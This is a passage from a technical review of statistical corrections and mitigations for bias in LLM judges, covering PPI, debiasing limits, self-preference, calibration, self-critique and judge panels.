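| PPI | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |
| PPI++ | 3.3 points | 2.6 points |

In practice, developers have to estimate the best weight from the same few human labels, which can make the estimate unreliable. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, pulls the estimated weight towards a more stable target and allows for the remaining uncertainty. The accompanying software reports no statistics on fewer than 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb based on simulations, Arawjo considers a judge worth using if $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between human and judge scores, is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.14 at 30% disagreement and 0.49 at 15%.

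An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, estimates how often the judge correctly identifies wins and losses, then uses those rates to convert its reported win rate into an estimate of the true one. This generalises the random-error formula used earlier for small judges. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, the correction has higher variance than PPI. It divides by a number that approaches zero as the judge gets worse, and at 30% disagreement its standard error in the example would be about 9 points.

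Using no correction is worse still, because the result looks precise. The judge's raw 72% has a standard error of only 1 point, which seems to rule out the human win rate of about 60%. Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, raw judge scores were most likely to produce a false positive when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a small remaining bias is easier to mistake for a real effect when there is less random noise.

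### Human labels on the trained policy's answers

PPI works whatever the cause of the judge's errors, so it applies unchanged to a shared judge. It requires the human-labelled comparisons to be a random sample of those that the win rate covers, with the same policy, opponent and mix of prompts. Dorner and colleagues stress that a judge's bias can vary widely between models and needs a new estimate for each.

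In the cheerful-offer example, correcting for the judge's error on the starting policy would leave the reported win rate at 58%, because that error is zero, when people would say 50%. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, the same correction would have raised the trained policy's win rate from 47% to about 54%, although people gave it 43%.

Labels that DDPO or DIPO used in training can't serve this purpose either, because they apply to answers from an earlier model and the policy has already been fitted to them.

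Training can also make the judge less useful for PPI. In Zhou's mathematics audit, the judge accepted far more wrong answers after training. Calculated from the published error rates, $\rho^2$ between its verdicts and the answer key was about 0.08 before training and at most about 0.02 afterwards. PPI++ would still have given an unbiased estimate of accuracy, but almost all the information would have come from the trusted labels. The tests by Chen and colleagues and by Arawjo used simulations and existing evaluation data, not policies trained on the judge's labels, so nobody has measured how much human labelling PPI++ saves for such policies.

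### At best, half the human labels

With unlimited judge verdicts, PPI++ makes each human label worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using the same data can do better. Their main theorem shows that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time and is no more accurate than the evaluated model. Such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

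For a win rate, the evaluated model's "accuracy" is the share of comparisons that people say it wins, and the judge's is the share on which it agrees with them. Suppose that people prefer the policy 90% of the time. A judge that always chose the policy would agree with them 90% of the time but provide no information. A better judge might identify every loss but also mislabel another 10% of comparisons as losses. It would also agree with people 90% of the time, but its $\rho^2$ would be 0.44, so 200 human labels combined with its verdicts would be worth at most 360 human labels alone.

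The theorem doesn't cover the earlier example, where the judge's agreement of 70% or 85% is higher than the policy's win rate. A more general version limits the gain to a factor of $2/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the judge's error rate divided by the policy's loss rate. At 85% agreement the limit is a factor of 5.6, but the actual factor is just under 2.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, the knowledge exam, and on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge. The factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often well below 2. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. Larger savings are possible when judging a task is much easier than doing it.

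A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If people and the judge each prefer the policy 90% of the time, independently, they agree on 82% of comparisons and the judge has no bias. But the correlation between their verdicts is zero, so using the judge saves no labels. High agreement also doesn't rule out a large bias. At 85% agreement, the judge could overstate or understate a win rate by up to 15 points, so only a gap of more than 30 points between two policies' win rates would guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly.

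These limits matter for small differences between training methods, such as DIPO's lead of at most about 3 points over naive IPO. Estimating just one win rate of around 58% with a standard error of 1 point takes about 2,400 human labels without a judge. With unlimited judge verdicts, PPI++ would reduce that to about 2,100 if the judge disagreed with 30% of the human labels, and to about 1,200 if it disagreed with 15%.

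### Why verdicts alone cannot reveal the bias

A cheaper idea is to estimate the judge's bias from its own verdicts and remove it, without asking people at all. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that this generally can't work. They extend the Bradley–Terry model so that each answer has a quality $q$ and a feature $x$, such as elaborate wording:

$$P(\text{judge picks } a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\big(q_a - q_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

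$c$ is the judge's bias towards the feature, and $\kappa$ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Adding $\delta x$ to every answer's quality and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves all the probabilities the same, so every split between quality and bias fits the verdicts equally well.

In the running example, the judge picks the answer with a cheerful offer 70% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.85. Perhaps the offer adds nothing and the judge has a bias of 0.85, or the offer improves the answer by 0.85 and the judge is fair. Collecting more verdicts doesn't show which is true. In 48 sets of real verdicts, changing $c$ and refitting the qualities made no difference to the fit, and neither did having 26 times as many comparisons. Position bias is an exception, because researchers can swap the order of the answers without changing their content.

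The same problem arises if $x$ marks the answers written by the trained policy. All of its answers have the mark and none of its opponent's do, so a shared judge's verdicts don't show whether the policy is better or the judge favours it. Adding a second judge shows only how far the two judges differ, which is also all the leakage score measures.

Software can still produce a "debiased" score, but this requires an added assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to the feature. Xu and colleagues found that the correction helps when this is roughly true and does harm when the correlation between quality and the feature exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 across their settings. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to be better. Removing the judge's apparent preference for length lowered the share of the best summaries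 it identified from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, where GPT-4's rankings served as the truth, the share fell from 58% to 52%.

LLMBar includes pairs in which the wrong answer is superficially attractive. On one adversarial subset, correcting for length and formatting raised agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, agreement hardly changed, from 94% to 93%. The correction was fitted using human labels, so these results do not show that verdicts alone are enough to fit one.

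These results suggest that if training made a policy's answers both longer and better, adjusting win rates for length may remove some of the real improvement along with the bias.

Xu and colleagues tested two ways to supply the missing information. The first applies the correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the raw verdicts do. With 40 trusted comparisons, this rule allowed the correction in 59% of trials where the feature was unrelated to quality, and in none where it was a legitimate sign of quality.

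The second shows the judge the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. Since only the style differs, the verdict measures how much the judge prefers elaboration. People may share that preference, so human labels are still needed to tell how much of it is bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared plain text with the same content in markdown, a simple system for formatting headings and lists. On 30 such pairs, four of five judges chose markdown 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

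Some judges need more correction than others. Xu and colleagues tested 15, and the correction helped five cheaper models a good deal when the feature was known to be irrelevant. For GPT-4o-mini, it raised the share of the best answers found from 56% to 76%. Most leading models found all the best answers without correction. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge for two of the main DDPO experiments, but the size of the effect in those two experiments is unknown because Xu and colleagues tested the correction on specially built lists of facts. They also did not test policies trained on the judge's labels.

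### Instructions, reasoning and calibration

Li and colleagues tried several remedies for preference leakage in a test that comes closer to the shared-judge case. They had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers that already had human verdicts. One answer in each pair came from a model they class as a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured error bias, which is the share of the student's losses that GPT-4 wrongly counts as wins minus the share of the student's wins that it wrongly counts as losses. A judge that makes both mistakes at the same rate scores zero.

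| Change to GPT-4 as judge | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Different instructions | 18.3 |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrased answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Only contextual calibration made a large difference. It fits an adjustment on a held-out set and applies it to the judge's scores. With 1,000 pairs, each figure would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary.

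The paraphrasing result seems to conflict with their rewriting test, in which removing style or formatting cut the leakage score by up to half. But the two tests used different judges, students and measures. The leakage score falls whenever two judges agree more with each other, even if neither agrees more with people, whereas error bias compares GPT-4's verdicts directly with human ones.

Vicuna and Alpaca were trained on text from OpenAI's models, so the test covers models related to the judge, GPT-4, but no policies trained on its preference labels. Contextual calibration would be worth testing on the two DPO policies from the same study.

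More elaborate prompts can improve a judge's general accuracy. Soumik compared nine strategies on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. One strategy, which combined written reasoning, scores on five criteria and judging in both orders, raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71%. Gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small and not statistically significant. Some of the improvement may come from ties, since the method records a tie whenever the two orders disagree and the human labels include ties. None of the tests involved policies trained on the judges' own labels.

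Reasoning does not reliably remove self-preference either. Roytburg and colleagues also ran their control on judges that reasoned before choosing an answer. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B still chose its own wrong answers about 19 points more often than other models' wrong answers, while Llama-3.1-8B chose its own less often.

### Hiding authorship

If judges favour text they recognise as their own, disguising that text should reduce the bias. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this with five models that answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged pairs in which exactly one answer was right. DeepSeek-V3 gave its own answers a win rate of 73%, although they were right in only 66% of the pairs.

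Before the judge saw a pair, another model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then recognised their own answers less often, and they chose the correct answer more often when their own was wrong. Editing a judge's own text changed its verdicts much more than editing text from other models. People rated the original and edited versions as equal in quality, so lower quality is unlikely to explain the result.

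Mahbub and Feng then had each judge rewrite its competitor's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the same style. This increased recognition and self-preference. With no difference in style, the judges seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with.

The second result matters more for a shared judge, which can hardly recognise the policy's answers. Disguising authorship may therefore achieve little, and paraphrasing preserves any errors the policy has learned from the judge. Mahbub and Feng tested only judges' evaluations of their own answers, so neither technique has been tried on a policy trained with the judge's labels.

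### Splitting up the verdict and criticising it

Yang and colleagues had the judge compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity instead of giving one overall verdict. The answer that won on at least three of the five was the winner. They tested this on four of the judges with strong self-preference, using the same pairs of roughly equal answers as before. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. It fell by 70% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and by an average of less than 20% for the other three. Just asking for reasoning before the verdict sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

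The cause of the improvement is unclear. Yang and colleagues say that their baseline scored each answer separately, but the baseline figures match those from their earlier direct comparisons. The method should also do little to correct a bias that affects several criteria at once. A judge biased towards long answers may score them higher on depth, clarity and relevance, which is enough to decide the vote. The study used answers from finished models and did not train any of them on the judge's labels.

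Another approach is to have the judge check its verdict for bias and then reconsider. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested this self-critique on three judges and seven biases, such as preferences for long answers, confident wording or invented citations. Scores improved in 20 of the 21 combinations. The largest gain was for Gemma 4 26B on length bias, from 76.4% to 91.6% correct.

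Warning the judge about the bias in advance was less consistent and lowered scores in seven combinations, but it worked better than self-critique against invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 78.8% of those pairs correctly without help, 84.4% with self-critique and 90.6% with a warning. Its critiques often identified a citation as fabricated but still described the verdict as unbiased.

Self-preference was not one of the seven biases, but Yin and colleagues checked whether the judge was reluctant to criticise its own decision by telling it that another model had made it. This changed the scores by at most 0.8 points. That rules out one kind of favouritism in the critique step, but it doesn't show whether the judge favours its own answers or those of a policy it has trained.

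In those experiments the critique prompt named the bias to look for. When Claude was told to look only for "any systematic bias", the average gain across the seven biases fell from 3.1 points to 1.8. The smaller gain is more relevant to a developer with a shared judge, who usually won't know which of the judge's biases the policy has learned. The pairs were mostly factual questions with a known better answer, and the study did not include policies trained on the judges' labels.

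### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Panels average out quirks that only one judge has. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts each judge to bring it closer to the group. Ten models answered 500 Arena-Hard prompts and judged one another's answers. Each judge's verdicts produced Elo ratings, which, as in chess, rise more after an unexpected win. A small neural network then learned to adjust the size of each rating change. One of its inputs is how similar each candidate answer is to the judge's own, which can indicate self-preference. Its training target is the average rating from all ten judges, so it needs no human labels.

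On 100 new prompts, the method reduced the spread between judges by up to 76% for individual models. This is weak evidence by itself, because the network was trained to reduce that spread. The rise in average correlation with human rankings, from 0.65 to 0.81, is better evidence. Judges had rated their own answers between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did. After the correction, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher.

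Zhang and colleagues warn that the method can reinforce a bias that most of the judges share. Suppose three judges pick the cheerful offer 70% of the time and a fourth picks it 50% of the time, which is also the rate for people. The consensus is 65%, and moving all four judges towards it makes the only accurate one worse. If one of the judges labelled a policy's training data, the method should reduce a preference that only that judge has but leave in place one that most of the judges share. Nobody has tested it on such a policy.

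### Family preference within a panel

The make-up of a panel also matters. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families judge one another's answers to 194 prompts, in both orders. No model judged its own text. The study found the 3.4 to 8.4 points of family preference mentioned earlier.

Awuni and colleagues measured family preference by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. By this measure, Qwen and Yi had the same family preference, 7.6 points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none. But a strong family deserves more support, and this second measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' ability.

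Much of the family effect seems to come from predictability, which fits the earlier explanation that judges favour predictable text. On average, judges gave each token of a related model's text about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The study used a fixed panel and did not train any policies on the judges' labels.

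Other combinations of judges changed 18.5% of the pairwise results compared with a panel that gave each family equal weight. A balanced panel can dilute a preference that only one judge has. If one of four judges inflates a policy's win rate by 8 points and the others are unbiased, the panel's average is 2 points too high, but it is 8 points too high if all four inflate it by 8 points.

### Nine judges with two votes' worth of information

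Panels also reduce random errors less than their size suggests. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, averaging their votes reduces noise only as much as this number of independent judges would:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two explanations is more plausible, and 100 people had labelled each item. On the first dataset the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/4.13 = 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, about 2.6. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models on preference pairs, which gives a similar ceiling of 2.4.

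| Dataset | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |

If the judges had made their errors independently, the panel's accuracy on MNLI would have been about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected from independent errors. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. A test on preference pairs gave a similar result, with 2.0 effective judges.

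The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to panels, because Kohli used the human labels to identify that judge. A developer without such labels might pick any of the nine. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly chosen judge would be on average.

A preference that all the judges share would remain even if their errors were independent, because adding votes reduces the random variation around the panel's average verdict but doesn't change the average. Kohli tested judges on fixed items, not on policies trained with their labels.

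Zhou's mathematics audit comes closest to testing a panel as both labeller and judge. After the policy was trained against a panel of three models from different families, all three accepted its wrong answers more often, as did a judge outside the panel.
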